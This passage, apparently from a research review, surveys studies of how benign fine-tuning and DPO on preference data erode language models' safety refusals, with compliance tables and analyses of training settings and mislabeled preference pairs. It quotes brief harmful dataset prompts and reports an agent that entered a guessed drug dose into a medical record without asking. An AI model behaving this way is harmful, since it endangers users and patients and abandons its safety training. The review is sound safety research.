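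Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, argue that the most damaging harmless examples are outliers, meaning examples that would change the model's weights unusually strongly. This explanation doesn't require a comparison with harmful data. They used the same requests and five-point GPT-4 scoring as Qi and colleagues, but reported the average score. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.18 before training and 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, so the random examples did no measurable damage. After 100 outliers it averaged 3.47, close to the 3.55 after 100 explicitly harmful examples. With Dolly, the averages were 1.21 after random examples and 3.71 after outliers.

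In a first version of this work, more than 90% of the outliers had very short answers. Short answers alone were damaging. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, a model trained on extremely short answers replied only "Cocaine." The reply complied with the request but gave the user very little, and the model had become less useful in general. Brevity may also help explain why Alpaca's calculations did so much damage in He and colleagues' experiments, since many of the calculations ask only for a sum or a unit conversion.

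Guan and colleagues then corrected their measure so that it no longer favored short answers. The new outliers did even more damage, and the models trained on them wrote longer and more detailed harmful answers. Short answers therefore can't fully explain the damage.

It is hard to say which of the two theories is right. Guan and colleagues also tested the examples picked out by He and colleagues' method, and these did about as much damage as the outliers, with average scores of 3.52 for Alpaca and 3.40 for Dolly. The two theories may describe many of the same examples, because an aligned model rarely gives harmful answers and would have to change a great deal to learn them. The model's behavior before training may matter too. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful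 ones.

### Does it matter how the model learned to refuse?

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause in the safety training before fine-tuning. They argue that refusals are more fragile when the safety data resemble the fine-tuning data. If so, a model that learned to refuse from a narrow range of examples would lose that behavior when fine-tuning covers the same range.

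To control the safety data, Hsiung and colleagues did the safety training themselves. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base models on ordinary conversations mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. For each later task, they made one model with the safety examples most similar to the task data, one with the least similar and one with a random selection. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries.

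In all eight comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two amounts of safety data and two tasks, the model with the least similar safety data complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning than the model with the most similar data. The gap ranged from 3.0 to 10.3 points. Random safety data should have led to a result in between, but in three of the four comparisons with Alpaca it led to higher compliance than either.

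The largest gap may also overstate the effect of similar safety data. It comes from the 13-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples, which complied with 80.3% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on SAMSum if its safety data were similar and 70.0% if they were not. But models with similar safety data already complied with more harmful requests before fine-tuning (16.7% on average, compared with 10.3%), so more than half of the final gap may have existed from the start.

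The smaller models give a fairer test because they started with nearly equal rates. Their gaps were between 3 and 7 points, about the size of the differences Cao and colleagues found between seeds. The gaps all ran in the same direction, which suggests a real but probably small effect. The amount of safety data mattered more. After training on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with 32.3% of harmful requests if it had learned from the full set of about 7,700 safety examples, and with 45.3% to 56.3% if it had learned from only 1,000.

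SAMSum, a narrow task of summarizing chats, also complicates the split between instructions and narrower tasks. The larger model complied with more harmful requests after SAMSum than after Alpaca, whichever safety data it had been trained on. One possible reason is that a summary is free text, more like an Alpaca answer than a multiple-choice letter. Another is that these models had much lighter safety training than a released chat model, so they may have lost their refusals more easily.

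### Can a developer avoid the damage by choosing better examples?

Guo and colleagues tested whether a small number of bad examples did all the damage in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If so, a developer could remove them and keep the refusals. Researchers in two earlier studies had blamed gradient conflict, in which the updates from certain examples work against the weights that produce refusals. Guo and colleagues used the ranking methods from those studies to find the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, then fine-tuned all the model's weights on them.

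They repeated the test with two versions of the model that they had given extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. The table shows harmful compliance on HEx-PHI.

| Starting model | Before | 100 random examples | 100 least conflicting, method of He and colleagues | 100 least conflicting, method of Guan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
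| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

In five of the six comparisons, the least conflicting examples did less damage than random ones, by 9 to 29 points. In the sixth, they did 7 points more. The rankings therefore partly predict how much damage an example does. But even in the best case, the model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Guo and colleagues, who favor an explanation based on the geometry of the weights, conclude that gradient conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

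The numbers support that conclusion but not their stronger claim that low-conflict and random examples do comparable damage, because a fall from 83.0% to 54.2% is large. The test also can't rule out that Alpaca contains 100 examples that would leave refusals intact, since the two rankings may have missed them. Some training data does leave refusals almost intact. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the same Llama model complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests after LoRA training on GSM8K.

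The results also differ greatly from those for Llama 2. He and colleagues used the same number of examples, learning rate and batch size as Guo and colleagues, but their least harmful Alpaca examples led to only 3.8% compliance. Random Alpaca examples led to 13.0% in He and colleagues' study and 76.2% in the test of the released Llama 3.1 model. The two teams used different requests and judges, which probably explains part of the gap. Differences between the models may explain the rest, since He and colleagues also found Llama-3-8B more vulnerable than Llama-2-7B to random examples.

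The choice of examples therefore explains a good deal about how severe the damage is, but much less about why it happens at all. Unusual or harmful-looking examples can't be the only cause, because a model can lose most of its refusals after training on 100 ordinary ones. Filtering a dataset like Alpaca may reduce the damage, but developers still need to test the filtered data on their particular model, with more than one seed.

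## How much depends on the training settings?

With the same model and the same harmless data, one choice of training settings can leave refusals almost intact and another can remove most of them. The learning rate matters most. It scales how far each update moves the weights. The batch size $B$ is the number of examples behind each update, and an epoch is one pass through the data. With $n$ examples and $E$ epochs, a run makes

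$$\text{updates} = E \times \lceil n/B \rceil$$

where the brackets round up to a whole number. If refusals disappear only under careless settings, developers can avoid the loss cheaply. If it persists under good ones, it is part of the price of fine-tuning.

### The case against careless settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause most of the damage. They started from the settings that Qi and colleagues had used, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and 16 examples per update, or about 900 updates for one epoch of Dolly. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs. They also tried gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each update and so works like a larger batch. These are the harmful compliance rates on AdvBench after training on Dolly:

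| Model | Default settings | Best settings found | Weight averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3 (3B) | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |

A learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ weakened the Llama model's refusals the most. Compliance was high after the first epoch and stayed high however long training continued. At $2\times10^{-5}$, longer training lowered compliance from 15.6% to 8.6%, so extra epochs don't necessarily weaken refusals further.

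The last column of the table comes from a method that keeps a running average of the weights:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after update $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ is the average, and $\eta$ sets how much of the previous average to keep. Kim and colleagues say that the average keeps the model near its aligned starting point, and they got the best balance of safety and usefulness with $\eta = 0.25$. The formula doesn't really support that explanation, because the starting weights' own share of the average is $0.25^t$, which is below 0.1% after five updates. If training instead continues from the averaged weights, the method just shrinks each update by a quarter, much like a lower learning rate. The improvement is large in all three models, but the reason is unclear.

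The AdvBench figures come from a search for refusal phrases, which can miss both refusals and harmful answers. The list of phrases includes "illegal", so an answer that explains how to steal a car and adds that this is illegal counts as safe. The scores GPT-4o gave the Llama model also improved, though, from an average of 1.59 out of 5 under the default settings to 1.34 under the best ones. More concerning, all three models did worse on complex but harmless prompts after tuning (the Llama model's score fell from 80.5% to 74.8%), so part of the improvement may be extra caution.

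The training data matters as well as the settings. When Kim and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a third collection of instructions, the model complied with none of the harmful requests.

### Do gentler settings just teach the model less?

A model trained with a learning rate of zero would keep every refusal but learn nothing, so settings that preserve refusals also have to be checked for usefulness. Kim and colleagues did this with MT-Bench. Llama trained with tuned settings scored slightly higher than Llama trained with default settings when the training data was Dolly, and slightly lower when it was Alpaca. But MT-Bench is a general test, and a model could do well on it without having learned much from the new data.

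Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured learning and forgetting separately. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions like those in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 128, the model's MMLU score rose by 9.3 points, but its average on five other tests, two of them about safety, fell by 33.0 points. With a lower rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ and smaller batches of 16, its MMLU score rose more, by 12.1 points, and its average on the other tests rose by 0.6.

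Good settings don't prevent forgetting on every task. Joshi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and bar exam questions, choosing the settings for each task that gave the best sum of new skill and retained skills. Before training, the model scored 77.2 on WildGuardTest, which checks whether it refuses harmful prompts. It scored 75.1 after chemistry and 73.8 after tool use, but 65.2 after the bar exam questions. When the settings were limited to those that lowered the average score on nine older skills by at most 2 points, the bar exam score rose by 7.3 points instead of 23.3. So for this task the developer had to choose between learning more and forgetting less. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports a similar problem: a small fixed learning rate severely hurt performance on the new task.

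The advice on batch size also conflicts. Kim and colleagues found larger batches safer, while Joshi and colleagues found that at low learning rates, the model learned at least as much from small batches as from large ones, without forgetting more. For a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches mean more updates, so the model can still learn when each step is small. A developer who copies only the batch size from either study may get a poor result.

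### One hundred examples and five thousand

Guo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that good settings are not enough to preserve refusals. They fine-tuned two released chat models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or an optimizer called ASAM. The table shows compliance with harmful requests on HEx-PHI and the MMLU score, both averaged over two seeds.

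| Model and method | Compliance before | After 100 | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAM | 6.2% | 63.3% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
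| Qwen2.5-7B, ASAM | 7.3% | 32.7% | 60.3% | 74.3% | 73.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

The runs on 100 examples were very short. Full fine-tuning used batches of 20, which gives five updates per epoch and 25 in total. LoRA used batches of 32, which gives four updates per epoch and 20 in total, or 15 if the software drops the incomplete last batch. With 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning took 1,250 updates and LoRA took 785.

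Full fine-tuning removed most of the Llama model's refusals in 25 updates, while LoRA removed none in about 20. The number of updates can't explain that difference. LoRA normally starts with one of its two added matrices at zero, so the model is unchanged at first and early updates have little effect.

LoRA's low figure may be partly due to how early the run ended. Guo and colleagues' shortest LoRA run stopped before 25 updates. Cao and colleagues used the same LoRA learning rate, and in the 22 of their runs that ended with clearly weaker refusals, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 updates, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200.

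### How much of this is general damage?

The most extreme results come from runs that damaged the model's general abilities. The 25 updates of full fine-tuning cut the Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 1,250 updates cut it to 28.0%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. No developer would release that model, and its 71.2% compliance is weak evidence of what competent fine-tuning does.

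MMLU is also usually one of the last scores to fall. After Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on bar exam questions, its MMLU score was almost unchanged, at 71.6%, but its score on competition mathematics dropped from 72.3% to 52.9%. They found that scores generally fell more on tests requiring free-form answers than on multiple-choice tests. A 13.6-point drop on MMLU after only 100 examples is therefore a sign of severe damage.

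Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning, the same rate that did so much harm in the other two studies. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also found that full fine-tuning at a high learning rate made safety decline faster and significantly reduced general quality.

General damage doesn't fully explain the loss of refusals, however. The Qwen model lost only 4.6 points on MMLU after 100 examples, but its compliance with harmful requests rose by 56 points. With ASAM it lost 1 point on MMLU and still complied with 32.7% of the requests. Guo and colleagues also taught the Llama model to answer science questions and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. Its accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller drop than in its refusals. Refusals seem more fragile than other skills, although MMLU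 alone can't rule out other damage to the Qwen model.

A lower learning rate doesn't stop full fine-tuning from weakening refusals either. Cao and colleagues used $2\times10^{-5}$, the default that Kim and colleagues began with, and Llama-3.1-8B still complied with more than half of the harmful requests in every run.

The evidence is mixed on whether the weakening of refusals depends on how far the weights move during training. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further complied more often. Joshi and colleagues measured the same kind of drift and found no noticeable difference in it between runs that caused catastrophic forgetting and runs that did not.

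A rough calculation is further evidence that distance isn't the full explanation. With the optimizers usually used for this training, each update moves a weight by about the learning rate, so the rate times the number of updates gives an approximate limit on the total movement. This limit is $900 \times 2\times10^{-5} = 0.018$ for Kim and colleagues' default run on Dolly, and $25 \times 5\times10^{-5} = 0.00125$ for Guo and colleagues' run on 100 examples. The second run did far more damage even though its limit is about 14 times smaller. The two studies used different models, requests and ways of judging answers, but it's hard to see how distance alone could produce this result.

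### Does a flatter solution help?

ASAM stands for adaptive sharpness-aware minimization. It looks for weights in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Instead of minimizing the loss $L$ at the current weights, it minimizes the worst loss nearby:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

In each update, the optimizer first finds the small weight change $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most, then computes the gradient at the altered weights and applies it to the original ones. The radius $\rho$ limits the size of the change, and $T_\theta$ allows larger weights to change more.

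ASAM gave weaker protection than LoRA. After 100 examples, the Llama model's compliance was 63.3% with ASAM and 75.4% with ordinary full fine-tuning, while the Qwen model's was 32.7% and 63.6%. After 5,000 examples, ASAM had almost no benefit for Llama and made Qwen slightly more compliant than full fine-tuning did. The comparison is a little unfair to ASAM because Guo and colleagues used batches of 10 for it, which meant twice as many updates.

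A likely weakness of ASAM is that it measures flatness only on the training data, here Alpaca. Small changes to the weights can barely affect the loss on Alpaca and still turn refusals into compliance.

### More safety training beforehand

Guo and colleagues tested whether strengthening refusals before helpfulness training protects them. They used the two versions of the Llama model that they had trained on extra safety examples, both of which started at 0% compliance.

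| Extra safety examples | Full, 100 Alpaca examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The version with 256 extra examples did worse than the released model in all four columns. The version with 10,000 did better in three of them, but it still complied with 59.6% of harmful requests after training on 100 benign examples. The extra training had also lowered its MMLU score by 5.6 points before any Alpaca training. For the Qwen model, both kinds of extra training led to higher compliance after LoRA training on 5,000 examples.

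The type of safety training made little difference. When Guo and colleagues used DPO instead of SFT for the safety training, compliance with harmful requests still rose from 0% to 67.0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples. Safety examples seem much more effective after the benign training than before it. A few dozen are then enough to restore refusals.

### Which part of the loss remains?

Good settings can prevent most of the sudden collapse, since LoRA on 100 examples left the Llama model's refusals and MMLU score almost intact. But refusals still weaken gradually as the amount of training data grows. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA version complied with 44.8% of the requests, while its MMLU score had fallen by only 3.3 points. Careless optimization doesn't explain that result well, although a lower LoRA learning rate might have reduced the compliance rate.

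The slower loss varies widely between models. Under the same LoRA settings, Qwen2.5-7B went only from 4.5% after 100 examples to 9.1% after 5,000. Training on a large dataset doesn't always cause a large loss. Kim and colleagues' tuned Llama 2 model complied with 8.1% of AdvBench requests after training on about 50,000 Alpaca examples.

It is also unclear whether the cause is the number of examples or the number of updates, because Guo and colleagues increased both together. Repeating the same examples seems less harmful than adding new ones. In the LoRA runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the share of unsafe answers generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. By the fifth epoch, it was back near its starting level on average for their two 8-billion-parameter models, while accuracy on the new tasks had usually kept improving. The researchers don't know why safety recovered.

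A developer can't find safe settings by monitoring the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues found that settings with nearly the same accuracy on the new task could differ sharply in how much the model forgot, and that this forgetting didn't show up in the training loss. But checking for it needn't take many tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, using only MMLU, a mathematics test and WildGuardTest led to the same choice of settings as their full set of nine tests on all three tasks.

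## Does preference optimization weaken refusals?

Preference optimization often weakens refusals, partly because some widely used preference datasets contain pairs in which the preferred answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses it. DPO on these pairs directly trains the model not to refuse, whereas SFT on benign data can weaken refusals only as a side effect. When training starts, the model is identical to its reference model, so every pair gets the same weight in the loss, including those that penalize refusals.

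### Harmful requests with a word limit

The clearest case comes from OLMo 2, because the Allen Institute for AI released copies of the model from before DPO (the SFT copy) and after it (the DPO copy). *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) compared the two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model. Both refused in all 100 attempts when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also included "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT copy still always refused, but the DPO copy complied 95% of the time.

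Xiao and Aranguri then tested 120 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Each request combined a harmful question or task with an instruction about length, tone or format. They collected 100 answers to each request and had GPT-5-mini judge which ones were harmful. The harmful compliance rate rose sharply from the SFT copy to the DPO copy, but only when the formatting instruction was included. The rise was even larger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and it also appeared with more naturally worded requests. A safety test that used only harmful questions without such instructions could have missed most of this increase.

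### Tracing the change to training pairs

To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri looked for training pairs whose two answers differ in the same way as the model's answers before and after DPO. To get clean examples of the changed behavior, they had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept only the 150 requests that the DPO copy answered harmfully with the instructions and safely without them, and that the SFT copy answered safely both times.

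For each of these 150 requests, they ran both copies' answers through the SFT copy and recorded its activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes as it reads text. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average of these activations over the answer $y$ to the request $x$. Subtracting one average from the other describes how the answer changed, and averaging over all the requests gives a single vector for the behavior:

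$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\Big[a\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{DPO}}\big) - a\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{SFT}}\big)\Big]$$

They did the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected answer from the preferred one, and then compared the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d_j = a(x_j, y_{w,j}) - a(x_j, y_{l,j}), \qquad \text{score}_j = \frac{v\cdot d_j}{\|v\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is high when the step from the rejected to the preferred answer points in the same direction as the change DPO caused, and negative when that step points the opposite way.

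Such a similarity could be a coincidence, so Xiao and Aranguri tested whether the vector affects behavior. They added $v$ to the SFT copy's activations as it generated responses. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction but hardly more often with plain ones, the same pattern DPO had produced.

In the five highest-scoring pairs (0.57 to 0.59), the preferred answer complied and the rejected answer refused. In one of them, the user wanted a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The preferred answer was the poem, and the rejected one explained that mocking people for their looks is disrespectful. The five lowest-scoring pairs (−0.57 to −0.63) were the reverse, with the refusal preferred. The dataset therefore pushed the model toward complying in some pairs and toward refusing in others.

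This could have happened without anyone intending it. To build the dataset, the Allen Institute had several models from a pool of 20 answer each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the rest. A refusal doesn't follow the user's instructions about length and tone, so it can easily get a lower grade than an answer that follows every instruction. That would also explain why formatting instructions affect the trained model so much, although Xiao and Aranguri didn't test this explanation.

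### Retraining on edited data

The stronger evidence comes from changing the data and running DPO again from the SFT copy. Xiao and Aranguri tried three changes to the set of about 378,000 pairs:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on math score (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | no noticeable change |
| Swap preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | small drop |
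| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | no significant change |

The first change removed only 8% of the data but eliminated most of the harmful behavior. Swapping worked better than removal because it turns each of the pairs into an example of refusing. The percentages are relative to a model retrained on the full dataset, so even the best result leaves about a sixth of that model's harmful answers.

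The 84% figure is less informative than it looks. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the source models in four ways, each giving a different set of four to drop, and the figure comes from the set that worked best. Dropping four models also removes far more data. If all 20 models had supplied answers equally often, about 37% of the pairs (around 140,000) would include at least one of the four. Many of those pairs would have been unrelated to harmful requests.

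Their activation-based ranking reduced the behavior most when they removed 30,000 pairs. When they removed only a small number, rankings based on an AI judge's toxicity scores or on gradients reduced it more. All three methods worked to some degree, so the result is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

Xiao and Aranguri describe many of the high-scoring pairs as apparently mislabeled, which is fair if the data is meant to keep a model from answering harmful requests. But most of their top five examples are crude or sexual comedy, and some developers would want a model to write a mocking poem about a politician. Some of the lowest-scoring pairs look worse as training data. In one, the preferred answer refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show. Removing pairs and swapping them both slightly increased over-refusal, so the edits did not simply correct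 errors.

The edits also don't fully explain why the model learned compliance from such mixed data. In a separate analysis, Xiao and Aranguri took harmful requests that only the DPO copy answered and grouped them with the most closely related training pairs. In one group, the preferred responses were compliant, as expected. In another, they were refusals, but the model had still learned to comply with the related requests.

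### Two more preference datasets

Another Goodfire team found the same problem in newer data and larger models. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a model would learn from preference pairs before training it. They studied the 259,922 pairs in Dolci, the preference dataset behind Olmo 3, and the roughly 337,000 pairs for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) presents this approach to a wider audience.

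The prediction relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature may correspond to a topic, a writing style or the language of refusals. Bhalla and colleagues grouped related features and measured which groups appeared more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. To test the prediction, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how the same groups changed in the model's answers. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). The test prompts came from Dolci, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts answers to unfamiliar requests.

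The researchers used the features to find preference pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests, often presented as fiction. One prompt describes an imaginary world without real-world ethics and asks the model, in the role of a rogue AI, to find a dealer who can supply a substance in discreet packaging. The preferred answer complies, and the rejected one refuses. One model refused to describe an illegal conversion of a handgun to automatic fire for a thriller before DPO, but tried to help afterward.

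To repair the data, Bhalla and colleagues gave every answer a refusal score, based on a direction in the SFT model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They ranked the pairs by how far the rejected answer's score exceeded the preferred answer's, dropped the top 5%, and ran DPO on the rest. This removed about 13,000 pairs from Dolci. The table shows each model's harmful compliance rate, averaged over several tests, and the share of harmless requests it answered.

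| Model | Harmful: SFT | Harmful: DPO | Harmful: DPO, 5% dropped | Harmless: SFT | Harmless: DPO | Harmless: DPO, 5% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% |

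DPO raised harmful compliance in all four models, though the rise of 1.2 points in Olmo 3 7B is too small to distinguish from chance without repeated runs. Tülu 3 70B had the largest rise, to more than two and a half times its rate before DPO. Many of the tests disguise their harmful requests with role-play or other tricks, so these rates don't show how the models respond to harmful requests made directly.

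DPO also raised the models' average scores on general ability tests by 3 to 12 points and led them to answer more of the harmless requests. Dropping the pairs changed the ability scores by no more than one point and, in most models, preserved about half or more of the improvement on harmless requests. Most of the extra harmful compliance could therefore have been avoided while keeping the gain in ability.

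The results for the two largest models are the most convincing because Bhalla and colleagues tried only one setting for them, dropping 5% of the pairs. For the smaller models, they tried dropping 1%, 3% and 5% and reported the setting that worked best.

They also tested a repair that keeps every pair and changes the loss. Let $\tilde s(y)$ be an answer's standardized refusal score and $\lambda$ a negative number. The loss for each pair becomes

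$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big(\tilde s(y_w)-\tilde s(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

If the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, the new term is positive, so the loss starts small and the pair has little effect on the model. If the preferred answer is the refusal, the term is negative and the pair has more effect than usual. Adding the term reduced Tülu 3 70B's compliance with harmful requests to 0.3%, but the model answered only 85.6% of the harmless requests, fewer than before DPO. Removing the pairs gave a better balance.

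The Allen Institute's own account of the work (Ai2, 2026) says that Goodfire traced part of the increase to pairs in Dolci that favored compliance. Dolci may contain such pairs for a different reason than the OLMo 2 data does. In part of Dolci, the larger model's answer is always marked as preferred over the smaller model's, a shortcut that the slides *from research to practice* present as a substitute for judging quality. If the smaller model refuses a harmful request and the larger one complies, training on that pair rewards compliance.

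### Is general preference data benign?

Dolci and the OLMo 2 preference set both contain harmful requests, and some of the pairs directly train the model to comply, so neither is benign data. A developer could still reasonably choose either one to make a model more helpful, without meaning to change its refusals. If refusals then weaken after DPO, the loss is unintended, but it is poor evidence that harmless training damages refusals. To test that, a researcher would first have to search the pairs for harmful requests, since a label such as "general" or "helpfulness" doesn't rule them out.

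The repairs also don't rule out damage from the remaining pairs. Bhalla and colleagues removed the pairs that most strongly favored compliance and kept the pairs that favored refusals, so the edited dataset also works as safety training. Harmful compliance fell below its SFT level in all four models, which is hard to explain if the rest of the data had no effect on refusals. That improvement could hide any damage from the harmless pairs.

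Removing the preference pairs that obviously reward a behavior doesn't always stop DPO from strengthening it. Bhalla and colleagues found a group of fan-fiction pairs in Dolci about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers wrote the scene and the rejected ones declined. A judge rated how strongly the model's stories showed this kind of content on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rose from 3.26 before DPO to 3.87 after it. It still rose to 3.91 when they removed these pairs before training, and to 3.83 when they used a keyword filter. They suggest that the SFT data had already taught the behavior, and that related pairs then strengthened it.

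DPO itself doesn't have to weaken refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes models trained to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, using pairs in which refusal is preferred to compliance. After DPO, they refused every harmful prompt in the test and 11.0% of the harmless ones. A model that had only SFT refused 40.5% of the harmless prompts.

### Pairs meant only for helpfulness

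Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, came closer to testing preference training aimed only at helpfulness. They trained two versions of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint on an extra 500 million tokens, one on ordinary web text and the other on text about harmful situations, with unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. Both then had the same SFT, which included refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table shows how far refusals of harmful requests fell during DPO, in percentage points averaged over three seeds.

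| Test | After web text | After safety text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The two versions had refused about equally often before DPO, so a safety test then would not have shown which one would lose more of its refusals. Lu and colleagues also found that a model given both safety text and other web text kept more of its refusals if the safety text came last.

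The version trained on safety text also kept more of its refusals than the other version when Lu and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. Both versions lost fewer refusals at a lower learning rate, but the gap between them remained.

These models are much weaker than released chat models because they were trained on only about 50 billion tokens, compared with about 4 trillion for the finished OLMo 2 1B. When training started from the finished model instead, the extra safety text gave almost no protection. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, but a separate classifier gave the same result on at least 97% of answers, so the counting method can't account for a 32-point fall.

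The experiment still doesn't show how much of the loss is a side effect, because UltraFeedback may itself contain pairs that favor compliance. Another result suggests that the loss doesn't require such pairs. The same models also lost refusals when Lu and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning on arithmetic, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct.

None of these experiments used a reward model trained only on helpfulness, though reward models are the other common way to learn from preferences. The problem could easily carry over, because a reward model learns from the same kinds of pairs. If compliant answers are usually preferred in those pairs, the model will tend to give compliance a higher reward.

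### Agents that kept most of their safety training

In Plaut (2026), *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, later preference training did little damage to earlier safety training. The models were agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Safety meant avoiding harmful actions, and most of the tasks were legitimate. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B looked up the current prescription, guessed a higher dose and entered it in the medical record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose instead.

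The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools. A third model rates the agent's actions for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Plaut used half the tasks for training and half for testing, and repeated the experiment with three different splits. Different models rated the training data and the tests, so an agent couldn't score well just by matching the quirks of the model that rated its training data.

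Plaut started with four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral NeMo and Phi 4. All had gone through safety training, yet they behaved unsafely on these tasks, usually by acting at the first opportunity without gathering information. The models had little safe behavior for helpfulness training to weaken, so Plaut first trained each one with DPO to be safer, and then again to be more helpful. Both rounds used LoRA.

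To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

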